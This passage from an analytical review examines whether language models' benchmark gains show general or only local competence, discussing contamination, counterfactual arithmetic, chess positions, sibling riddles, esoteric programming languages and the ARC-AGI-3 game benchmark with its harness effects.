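People who think dense coverage hides the gap can point to the MuSR result as close to a demonstration. Olmo 3 gained 20 points on MuSR questions it had never seen but did not improve on a related test of detective puzzles. An examiner with only the MuSR questions would have concluded that the model had generalised. The searches also found plenty of material that could provide such coverage, at least for common kinds of programming. However, if the detective puzzles were too hard for Olmo 3, they were a poor control, and the experiment can't show whether the improvement was as narrow as it looks.

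The best support for the second position, that varied training produces general skill, comes from MBPP. Repeating the same solutions helped almost only with the same questions, while varied solutions helped with other questions and with another test. Raventós and colleagues saw something similar when they increased the number of different rules in training. A supporter can add that many of the duplicates share only an algorithm with the test question, so a model that benefits from them must be recognising structure beneath the wording. However, the MBPP result is statistically much weaker than the MuSR one.

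The ZebraLogic result fits the third position. If changing the colours in a puzzle to shapes is enough to make a training example useless, developers will need an enormous number of examples to cover what people ask. The search also found no near-copies of MuSR, so even a task that researchers know well can be missing from a large training set. But the near-copies of ZebraLogic puzzles may have failed to raise scores because their worked reasoning was poor, in which case the result is only weak evidence about how much a good example helps with similar questions.

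Spiesberger and colleagues make a weaker claim than any of these readings. They conclude that soft contamination confounds benchmark gains, making them partly shallow, but they warn against reading their paper as debunking what models can do.

### Training split and test split

Many benchmarks come with a training split, a set of practice questions, as well as the test split that produces the score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model by RL on the practice questions and another directly on the test questions, and scored both on the test. If $A_{\text{train}}$ and $A_{\text{test}}$ are the two accuracies, their *Oracle Performance Gap* is

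$$\frac{A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{train}}}{A_{\text{test}}}.$$

On GSM8K, school-level maths word problems, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 87.0 per cent after training on the training split and 88.0 per cent after training on the test itself, a gap of about 1 per cent. The gap was no larger than this across four benchmarks and two model sizes. It stayed below 2 per cent with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, with a Llama model, and on medical and logical questions.

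Chen and colleagues conclude that the test questions contain almost nothing that the practice questions lack, so success on "unseen" questions of this kind no longer shows that a model generalises. This fits the MuSR result, where it made no difference which half of the mysteries a model had seen. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the idea with a thought experiment in which a model that has seen three word problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

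However, a gap near zero is what we would expect if the model had learned a general procedure from the practice questions. It could also mean that RL is a poor way to memorise a test. RL strengthens answers that the model already produces some of the time, and on three of the four benchmarks even training on the test questions raised scores by only 2 to 7 points, which leaves little room for a gap. The reported gain on the fourth, a set of medical exam questions called HeadQA, is much larger, from 52 to 76 per cent for the bigger model. This figure may be unreliable, because the paper gives the same HeadQA scores for the untrained models as for models trained to imitate the test answers, which suggests that one set of scores was copied by mistake.

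Training by imitation did produce large gaps, up to 36 per cent, and Chen and colleagues present this as the normal pattern, with RL as the exception. The comparison is doubtful because imitation damaged the models. On MATH, the bigger model's score fell from 68.8 per cent before any extra training to 64.2 per cent after it imitated answers to the test questions themselves.

Chen and colleagues then ran three stress tests. In one, a model's advantage from practising on a narrow cluster of problems shrank with distance from the cluster and finally reversed. In another, they sorted mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each. The five larger models had similar averages, between 78.6 and 80.1 per cent. On the hardest level, the model trained on it scored 64.0 per cent and the others about nine points less, a gap that the averages hid. Most of that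 lead was probably memory, because the researchers had tested the model on the same problems it trained on. In a follow-up with new problems of the hardest level, the corresponding model scored 52.5 per cent, in the middle of the range for the other four. The smaller models give better evidence that difficulty matters. Training on the easiest level helped with the hardest new problems, but less than training on the hardest level did. The untrained model scored 22.5 per cent on them, the one trained on the easiest level 32.5 and the one trained on the hardest 47.5.

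### Changing a familiar task

The third stress test changed a rule of mathematics and stated the change in the problem. The usual way to count the divisors of 12, which is $2^2 \times 3$, is to add one to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives $3 \times 2 = 6$. In one altered problem, the rule was to add the results instead, which gives 5. The model worked out the factors correctly but still answered 6. Across all the altered problems, accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent for the larger model and from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent for the smaller.

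Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the models recite and do not reason. The result does count against the view that these models had a fully general procedure, but the larger one still applied an unfamiliar rule correctly in four cases out of ten. People who can reason also find it hard to suppress a rule they have used for years. The researchers didn't test the models before RL, so the failures may be unrelated to training for the benchmark.

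These were small models from 2024, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a similar experiment on recent ones. It uses DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination, according to the research group Epoch AI. Another benchmark, MaxxBench, makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8 per cent of the original tasks and 62.5 per cent of the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8 and 68.0 per cent. If the changed tasks are no harder than the originals, a little under a fifth of each model's original score came from closeness to the published versions. The comparison doesn't measure difficulty independently, so the changed tasks may be harder and the true share smaller. The share could also be larger, because the changed tasks are still close to the originals and a model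 with only local competence might solve many of them.

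## Does performance fall as tasks move away from the training data?

A model with only local competence should do worse as tasks get further from its training data, even when they are no harder, whereas the performance of a model with general competence should hardly change. Chen and colleagues saw such a decline in one of their stress tests on a small model. Other researchers have looked for it in much larger models, whose training data they cannot see.

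Let $A(d,h)$ be a model's accuracy on tasks at distance $d$ from its training data and of difficulty $h$. If an unfamiliar task is also harder than the familiar one, the change in accuracy has two parts:

$$A(d_1,h_1)-A(d_0,h_0)=\underbrace{A(d_1,h_1)-A(d_0,h_1)}_{\text{distance}}+\underbrace{A(d_0,h_1)-A(d_0,h_0)}_{\text{difficulty}}.$$

Only the part of a performance drop caused by distance from the training data bears on the dispute. To isolate it, researchers need unfamiliar tasks that are exactly as hard as the familiar ones. Matching their difficulty is awkward because people usually judge how hard a task is by how often somebody fails it, and unfamiliarity itself can cause failure.

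The other hazard is that researchers have to estimate $d$ from public data, such as how often a chess position occurs in a database or how many projects use a programming language. Random errors in the estimate put some familiar tasks among the unfamiliar ones and make the decline look smaller. But if rare tasks also tend to be harder, the estimate partly measures difficulty, which makes the decline look larger.

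### Adding in base nine

An early attempt to hold difficulty fixed used counterfactual tasks, which keep the method of a familiar task but change one of its usual assumptions. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made eleven such tasks, including two-digit addition in other number bases. In base nine, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten, so 47 + 85 is 143 instead of 132. Anyone who knows the column method only has to change when they carry.

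When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it got 98.2 per cent of the sums right in base ten, but 74.0 per cent in base sixteen, 60.2 in base eight, 56.5 in base eleven and 38.6 in base nine. It could name the next number in each base at least 90 per cent of the time, so it had mostly understood the instructions. Without written steps, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 were nearly perfect in base ten, but none got more than a third of the sums right in any other base.

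Nine and eleven are the closest bases to ten, but eight and sixteen are more common in text because programmers use them. GPT-4's accuracy rose with how common a base was, not with how close it was to ten, as one would expect if the model depended on examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the bases were not quite equally difficult, since base eleven needs an extra digit and sums in base nine are slightly longer on average, but these differences seem too small to explain a fall from 98 to 39 per cent.

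GPT-4 was not simply reciting, though, since its accuracy in base nine rose to 88.4 per cent when the prompt included sixteen worked examples. Models that did better on an ordinary task also tended to do better on the altered one, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. All four models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

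### Three kinds of chess position

Researchers can estimate distance better in chess, because a public database holds more than 2.7 million games by strong players. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) used the database to build three sets of 500 positions. The familiar set contains opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in the database. For the intermediate set, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarded any position found in the database. These positions are new but still look roughly like the opening of a game. For the scattered set, they put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, producing positions that would hardly ever arise in play.

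Each model read a position as a line of text and named the move it thought best. The chess engine Stockfish then valued the position before and after the move, from the mover's point of view, in hundredths of a pawn. The loss is

$$\ell=\min\bigl(\max(0,\;v_{\text{before}}-v_{\text{after}}),\;1000\bigr),$$

so the best move loses nothing and giving away a pawn for nothing costs about 100. An illegal move counts as 1,000, the same as being checkmated.

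The table gives the percentage of illegal moves, with the average loss in brackets. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 (648) | 82.4 (893) | 95.8 (989) |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 (175) | 28.0 (514) | 67.6 (849) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 (56) | 21.0 (441) | 65.0 (838) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 (9) | 0.0 (70) | 12.4 (287) |
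| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 (14) | 8.2 (207) | 51.6 (729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 (35) | 17.0 (434) | 72.0 (830) |

(The GPT rows use moves written as a pair of squares and the other two rows use standard chess notation. The GPT models showed the same pattern in both.)

Every model did worse as positions became less familiar. Pleiss and colleagues also compared only the models' legal moves with those of a player who picks legal moves at random. In familiar positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much as the random player. On scattered boards, the GPT models did better than the random player only with more time to reason.

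However, scattered positions may be harder. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 depending on the set. Some sets may be harder for any player, or Leela's own training may have included few boards like these.

Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on illegal moves. They argue that the rules are the same in every position and that checking whether a move is legal takes no strategic skill. This is a good argument, but differences in difficulty affect this measure too. The player to move is in check in 54 per cent of the scattered positions, against 3.4 per cent of the intermediate ones and 0.4 per cent of the familiar ones. A player in check has to get out of it at once, which rules out most of the moves that would otherwise be legal. Depending on the model, between 57 and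 97 per cent of the illegal moves in scattered positions came when the player was in check.

When the king was not in check, illegal moves still became more common between the intermediate and the scattered set, rising from 32.7 to 51.7 per cent for GPT-4o, for example. But GPT-5 with moderate reasoning had a rate of only 0.9 per cent on scattered boards without a check. A model that was able to apply the rules only in familiar positions could hardly have achieved such a low rate. Claude's rate of 72.0 per cent on scattered boards needs correcting, because 200 of its 500 answers hit a length limit that the researchers had set. Excluding those answers, its rate of illegal moves is 54.3 per cent.

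The study also reports slower progress on unfamiliar positions. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the average loss fell by 71 per cent on familiar positions, 35 per cent on intermediate ones and 9 per cent on scattered ones. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, it fell by 70, 11 and 6 per cent. Pleiss and colleagues think that continuing to refine such models may be bringing ever smaller gains in generalisation. But their comparison uses GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, which leaves out its ability to reason at length before it answers. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss on scattered positions was about two thirds lower than GPT-4o's, a much larger drop than the 9 per cent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

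They also infer that reasoning works mainly by amplifying what a model has memorised. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per familiar position, and each thousand tokens reduced the loss by 22.5 per cent. The figures were 11,800 tokens and 7.2 per cent for intermediate positions, and 17,000 tokens and 3.8 per cent for scattered ones. With minimal reasoning, the loss on scattered positions was 16 times the loss on familiar ones. With moderate reasoning, it was 25 times.

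The ratio is misleading here. It rose because GPT-5's loss on familiar positions fell almost to zero, even though the difference in loss between the two sets shrank from about 7.8 pawns to about 2.8. Any player needs less thought to play well in an opening they know by heart than in an unfamiliar position, so the results fit a slow, error-prone general procedure at least as well as they fit an amplified memory.

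The researchers collected the GPT answers in autumn 2025 and the others in March 2026. They did not test the leading models of late 2026, or Gemini and Claude with longer reasoning, so the study does not show how much of the decline remains.

### Changing only the numbers

Difficulty is easier to control if the unfamiliar task is the same problem with different details. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models how many brothers and sisters a girl called Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. They made four versions of this riddle that differed only in the number of brothers and sisters, with at most seven of either, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times.

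GPT-4 answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never. Its average across the four versions was 48 per cent, far from its score on either of those two. GPT-4o averaged 59 per cent and Claude 3 Opus 51 per cent, and their scores also varied widely between versions. Most of the other models scored below 40 per cent, and several never answered correctly. Rewording the instructions did not remove the variation.

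The models could do each part of the problem. When the researchers kept the opening sentence but asked how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total, models that had failed the riddle mostly succeeded, and their accuracy largely stopped varying with the numbers used. The total number of girls is also the answer to the riddle. So the failures came from working out what the riddle asks, which the models could do with some numbers but not others.

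Reasoning models did better but were still inconsistent. On a version about friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 per cent across six sets of numbers and OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 53 per cent. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 0.3 per cent, although it scored 94 per cent on MATH-500, a test of much harder problems.

These swings are strong evidence that the models lacked a reliable procedure for the riddle, but weaker evidence that performance falls with distance from the training data. Nobody knows whether the numbers GPT-4 handled well were closer to its training data than the others, and an unstable procedure alone could produce the same pattern.

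In another experiment, the researchers controlled the distance from the training data by training Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored close to zero, on examples of the original riddle. It then got most versions of that riddle right nearly every time and did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still did badly on a very similar riddle that mentions both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after the original riddle became public, showed the same pattern without the researchers training it. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the riddle was in its training data, but they cannot check.

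Two of OpenAI's models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70 per cent over the harder versions, and their scores varied little between versions. Nezhurina and colleagues say they cannot rule out contamination there either. That is fair, but if failure shows a lack of generalisation and success may come from contamination, the test can only count against a model. Nezhurina and colleagues report only on models from 2025 or earlier, so the study does not cover the leading models of late 2026. They also acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse, so newer models might handle this family of riddles and still have widely varying scores on others.

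### The same program in a rare language

For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, and asked for solutions in Python, JavaScript and five languages that people invented largely for amusement. Each problem's wording, inputs and correct outputs stay the same across languages. One of the invented languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which move along a strip of memory cells and change them one step at a time. In another, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. On the code-sharing site GitHub, about 685,000 projects carry the label Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays.

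The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In rare programming languages, with the language's documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 11.2 per cent. GPT-5.4 reached that score in Befunge-98, a language written on a grid, using up to five attempts with error messages in between. The other models were o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. They solved only problems from the easiest of four levels, and no model solved anything in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples raised scores by less than one point on average.

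The inventors of these languages made them hard on purpose, so the comparison does not control for difficulty. Sharma and Chopra reply that AI has solved olympiad mathematics, so difficulty alone can't explain scores this low. But a model can be good at proofs and still make mistakes tracking a few hundred memory cells. Scarcity does not predict the scores very well either. Among the rare languages, the models did best on Befunge-98 and worst on Whitespace, even though Befunge-98 has fewer GitHub projects (86 against 125). Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a proper test would need an artificial language of matched complexity, with researchers controlling how much of it a model sees in training.

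Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same problems, but let them edit files and run their programs any number of times. Each model worked inside a harness, the software that feeds it tasks, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. It could submit three answers per problem. Across four of the languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7 per cent of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7 and Kimi K2.5 11.3. In Whitespace, GPT-5.4 solved all of the problems, up from none in the earlier test.

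The strongest agents often avoided writing the rare language directly. In one Brainfuck problem, Opus first wrote a program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate a Brainfuck program thirteen times as long, and this version passed. Nobody had suggested this approach. When the researchers banned such generators, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79.

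The agents succeeded by turning the task back into Python, where their training is densest. This can be read as a sign that their competence is local, or as a sign that it is general, since finding a route from a strange language to a familiar one is a good example of general competence. The researchers also gave weaker agents a written description of the strategy, which hardly helped, and then a small library of Python helper code. With the library, Sonnet went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini seem to have lacked the tools to carry out the strategy rather than the idea itself.

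The same study contains some of the best evidence that familiar tasks can hide large differences between models. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 78.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to popular Python projects, but they were 88 points apart in the rare languages. Part of that difference may come from difficulty, since a test on which no model scores near the maximum can separate models better. But GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 show that not every model has this hidden gap, at least when it has tools. Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026.

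Tests in programming languages designed for real work help separate the effect of scarce training data from that of deliberate difficulty. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) compares four models on common languages and on Gleam and MoonBit, for which training material is very scarce. All four did well in Python and Java but scored only between 0 and 20 per cent in the scarce languages. The models had no extra training or worked examples, so they may have failed partly because they didn't know the syntax, which a manual could fix. An earlier test, *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), found no positive link between a language's popularity and models' scores. For example, Qwen2.5-14B did slightly better in PHP than in Java. But it solved only about 2 per cent of the problems at the first attempt in either language, which is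 too few to reveal much of a pattern.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested models on unusual programs in a familiar language. The models had to predict the number a program returns when it ends. Every model that got at least 45 per cent right on programs written by people did worse on programs from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random code to find bugs. The average drops ranged from 13 to 40 percentage points. Two of the models tested, DeepSeek-Qwen 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, are small and not recent. Random code may also be harder to follow regardless of what a model was trained on.

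### Whether people do worse too

People are also worse at unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks. Most adults who can add in base ten would make mistakes in base nine, and chess masters rely heavily on recognising groups of pieces they have seen before. If a drop in accuracy were enough to show that competence is local, human competence would often be local too.

Wu and colleagues respond by distinguishing competence from performance. They expect people to do worse on altered tasks when hurried, but to recover when they have time to think and revise. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test people, but it is plausible, and it suggests a better test than the drop in performance alone, which is to measure how much extra time helps. Extra time should help a great deal if someone has a general procedure that works and only needs to apply it carefully, but it should do little for someone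 who has only a store of similar cases.

Pleiss and colleagues have no human scores on their positions either. The closest evidence they cite is a 2023 experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which experts and novices had to detect a double check. People were slower when unfamiliar letters replaced the normal piece symbols, but both groups made errors less than 1 per cent of the time. This supports the idea that people follow the rules in strange conditions, though spotting one kind of check is much easier than choosing a move on a board of scattered pieces. The people could also see a board, while the models had to reconstruct one from a line of text. Nezhurina and colleagues say that adults, and arguably children, can easily solve the Alice riddle. This is probably true, but it is their judgement about a simple problem.

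The one human example for the rare languages is a researcher behind EsoLang-Bench, who wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages using only the documentation that the models received and an interpreter to run the programs. So a capable person can learn these languages from a manual. But the researcher had no time limit and was not restricted to five attempts. The fairer comparison is with the agents in the later study, which could also run and correct their programs without limit. Under those conditions, GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the problems, while Kimi K2.5, with the same tools and number of submissions, failed almost nine in ten.

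## What success on deliberately new tasks shows

Rare programming languages and scattered chess boards are unfamiliar to models, but they may also be hard for people. The third dispute is about tasks that people designed to be new and tested on members of the public, so a model's low score can't simply mean the task is impossible. The best known are the three ARC-AGI benchmarks. Chollet introduced the first in 2019, alongside his argument that developers can increase a system's skill by adding training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series and a yearly competition.

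### How the first two tests wore out

A task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule and the official scores come from private tasks, so memorised answers don't help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but needs longer reasoning. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task.

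OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. At the end of that year o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet said OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public practice tasks, which the rules allowed. He still called the result a surprising advance in adapting to new tasks.

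By 2026 the foundation was more suspicious. In its paper, the foundation describes how a developer's training data could cover even a test with private questions. A model invents more tasks of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains on the reasoning behind the correct ones. After millions of tasks, the training data would include tasks very similar to the private questions, and the model would hardly need to adapt. The foundation believes this has happened to both tests, "either incidentally or intentionally". This is the coverage claim on a small scale, applied to a benchmark whose designers tried to prevent such coverage.

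The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion. The foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, and in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code, so Gemini 3 had almost certainly trained on ARC material. However, a model could learn the colour code from the public tasks, which have been on the web for years, without seeing millions of generated puzzles.

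A result from the 2026 competition is better evidence that narrow training can raise scores on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. A network that small has presumably learned little besides how to solve puzzles of this type. The 2025 winner scored 24.03 per cent, though on a different set of tasks.

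### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and pictures of familiar objects, so knowledge of the world should help little.

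The designers also required each game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. They treated two games in the set as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

This has the merit of measuring similarity without looking at whether any model succeeds. But the bar is low. Let $K(A)$ be the length of the shortest program that solves game $A$. A program that solves both games also solves the harder one, so

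$$K(A,B)\;\ge\;\max\bigl(K(A),K(B)\bigr)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\bigl(K(A)+K(B)\bigr).$$

If the programs were as short as possible, two games would fail the check only if they needed almost the same solution. Real programs are longer than necessary, which makes the check somewhat stricter in practice, but games with a lot in common can still pass.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private: the foundation uses them to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private, and the foundation uses them for the competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

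### Counting moves

A player's score depends on how many actions they need the first time they meet a game. If successful people typically need $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the model scores

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2},$$

with a cap slightly above 1. Using twice as many actions as people earns 25 per cent, and using ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and the scores are then averaged over all games. The idea is that a player who quickly works out the rules wastes few moves, while one who tries everything wastes a great many. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count.

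The foundation collected the human figures from 458 people in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that $h$ is now the median count among players who completed the level. Originally, it was the second-best player's count, which sometimes rewarded luck.

These data provide human scores, which the studies of chess and rare languages almost entirely lacked. They also show that the games are not easy. When the foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. Players solved every level in 145 of the 342 attempts (42 per cent) on the public games. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who played another did. Players who fail a level do not affect $h$, so a score of 100 per cent is well above the average person's. OpenAI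 estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public set.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent.

The foundation then went through 160 recorded games by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored under 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models kept mistaking the new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. In a game about combining keys, GPT-5.5 thought it was playing Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory. A model with only local competence would behave this way, playing the familiar game that most resembled the new one. In another game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while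 wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That result alone would have suggested that it understood the game, but the mistake did matter on the second level, which the model never solved.

Scores rose quickly in the summer. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in early July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent on 24 July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent in one that uses OpenAI's own way of managing memory. GPT-6.2 reached 100 per cent in November.

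ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and on average 51.7 per cent fewer per level. The foundation had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. But it found that models either failed to understand a game or, once they did, played about as efficiently as people.

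The records of Astra's play look quite different from those made in the spring. Its approach was much closer to a procedure for learning games than to a stock of known ones. The model kept notes in a shorthand it had made up, listing where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When the foundation let it run code, it built separate tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, added programs for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

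### What the harness contributes

A large part of the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent comes from memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output.

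The foundation now reports two kinds of score. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table gives percentage scores on the semi-private games, except for Sol, whose two scores come from OpenAI's test on the public games.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
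|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |

The order of the models depends on the column. Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 leads with memory features.

The higher scores are more informative for the dispute about coverage. The Provider Adapter contains nothing about the games, so it can't have supplied knowledge of how to play them. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly, and nobody would blame a lack of general ability. Extra thinking doesn't explain the difference either, because at its "low" reasoning setting Astra scored 17.5 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.0 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The foundation still has two reasonable points. It thinks a truly general system should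 manage with its own notes, and The Decoder reports that it defended a uniform set-up as the fairest way to compare companies.

Memory doesn't account for the whole rise, though. In the official harness, scores rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September. Sol would have scored roughly 30 per cent on the semi-private games with memory features, according to an estimate from the benchmark's scorecard quoted by the forum user intenex, so Astra was still about 70 points better.

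Other harnesses do supply knowledge. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tried them on the rest, where they either helped a great deal or not at all. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored zero with or without it. Here the engineers' strategies, rather than training examples, covered some games and missed others.

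In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a later harness that did far better. Schema has a model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against what the model has seen, and plan inside it. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the same public games where it had scored 13.3 and 38.3, and two Claude models together scored about 99. Zeng and colleagues didn't change the models' weights, but they gave games with a score below 80 a second attempt and kept the better result.

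So a model that seemed almost incapable of these tasks in July already had most of the abilities it needed, once people told it how to proceed. Similarly, in the rare-language experiments, a small library of Python code was enough to turn some weak agents into good ones. It is less clear whether this counts as the model's own general competence, because Schema provides a method of forming and testing hypotheses, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Schema's designers could also study the public games.

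The competition tests that last worry, since entrants never see the private games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent, according to Faisal's account of the results the foundation announced on 4 December. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard with an open Chinese model fitted onto a single graphics card. Its agents try a few moves at a time and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, and Frieder did not train any weights on the test games. Strategies written by people can therefore carry over to unseen games, much better than the foundation's first experiments suggested. However, these systems are still specialists, and nobody knows how they would do at anything other than ARC.

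### Could developers have covered the games?

In February 2026, a month before the launch, Chollet predicted that models would master the test in about a year. He said "numbers will go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted it, as he said they had done with ARC-AGI-2. (Both remarks appear in the forum thread that intenex started.) Scores rose even faster than he expected, and he later estimated that progress had taken half the time.

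The higher scores don't prove that the laboratories targeted ARC-AGI-3. The forecast was only about what would happen if they did, and a real improvement in general ability would also have raised scores. There is little direct evidence of targeting. When Claude Opus 5 jumped to 30 per cent, Anthropic gave no explanation, and The Decoder considered specially labelled data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. The foundation's analysis of GPT-6 Astra mentions nothing like Gemini's slip with the colours. For ARC-AGI-1 there is an admission that a developer used the public tasks, and for ARC-AGI-2 there is a well-founded suspicion, but for ARC-AGI-3 the evidence shows only that the laboratories had the opportunity.

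Developers have considerable opportunity to prepare models for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation published 25 games and 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing them, and a developer could have a model write thousands of similar games from these. All ARC-AGI-3 games use the same grid and the same few controls, have fixed rules with no chance events, and end in a definite win. The foundation describes the format as "tightly bounded". It tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect the training of a model it reaches over the internet.

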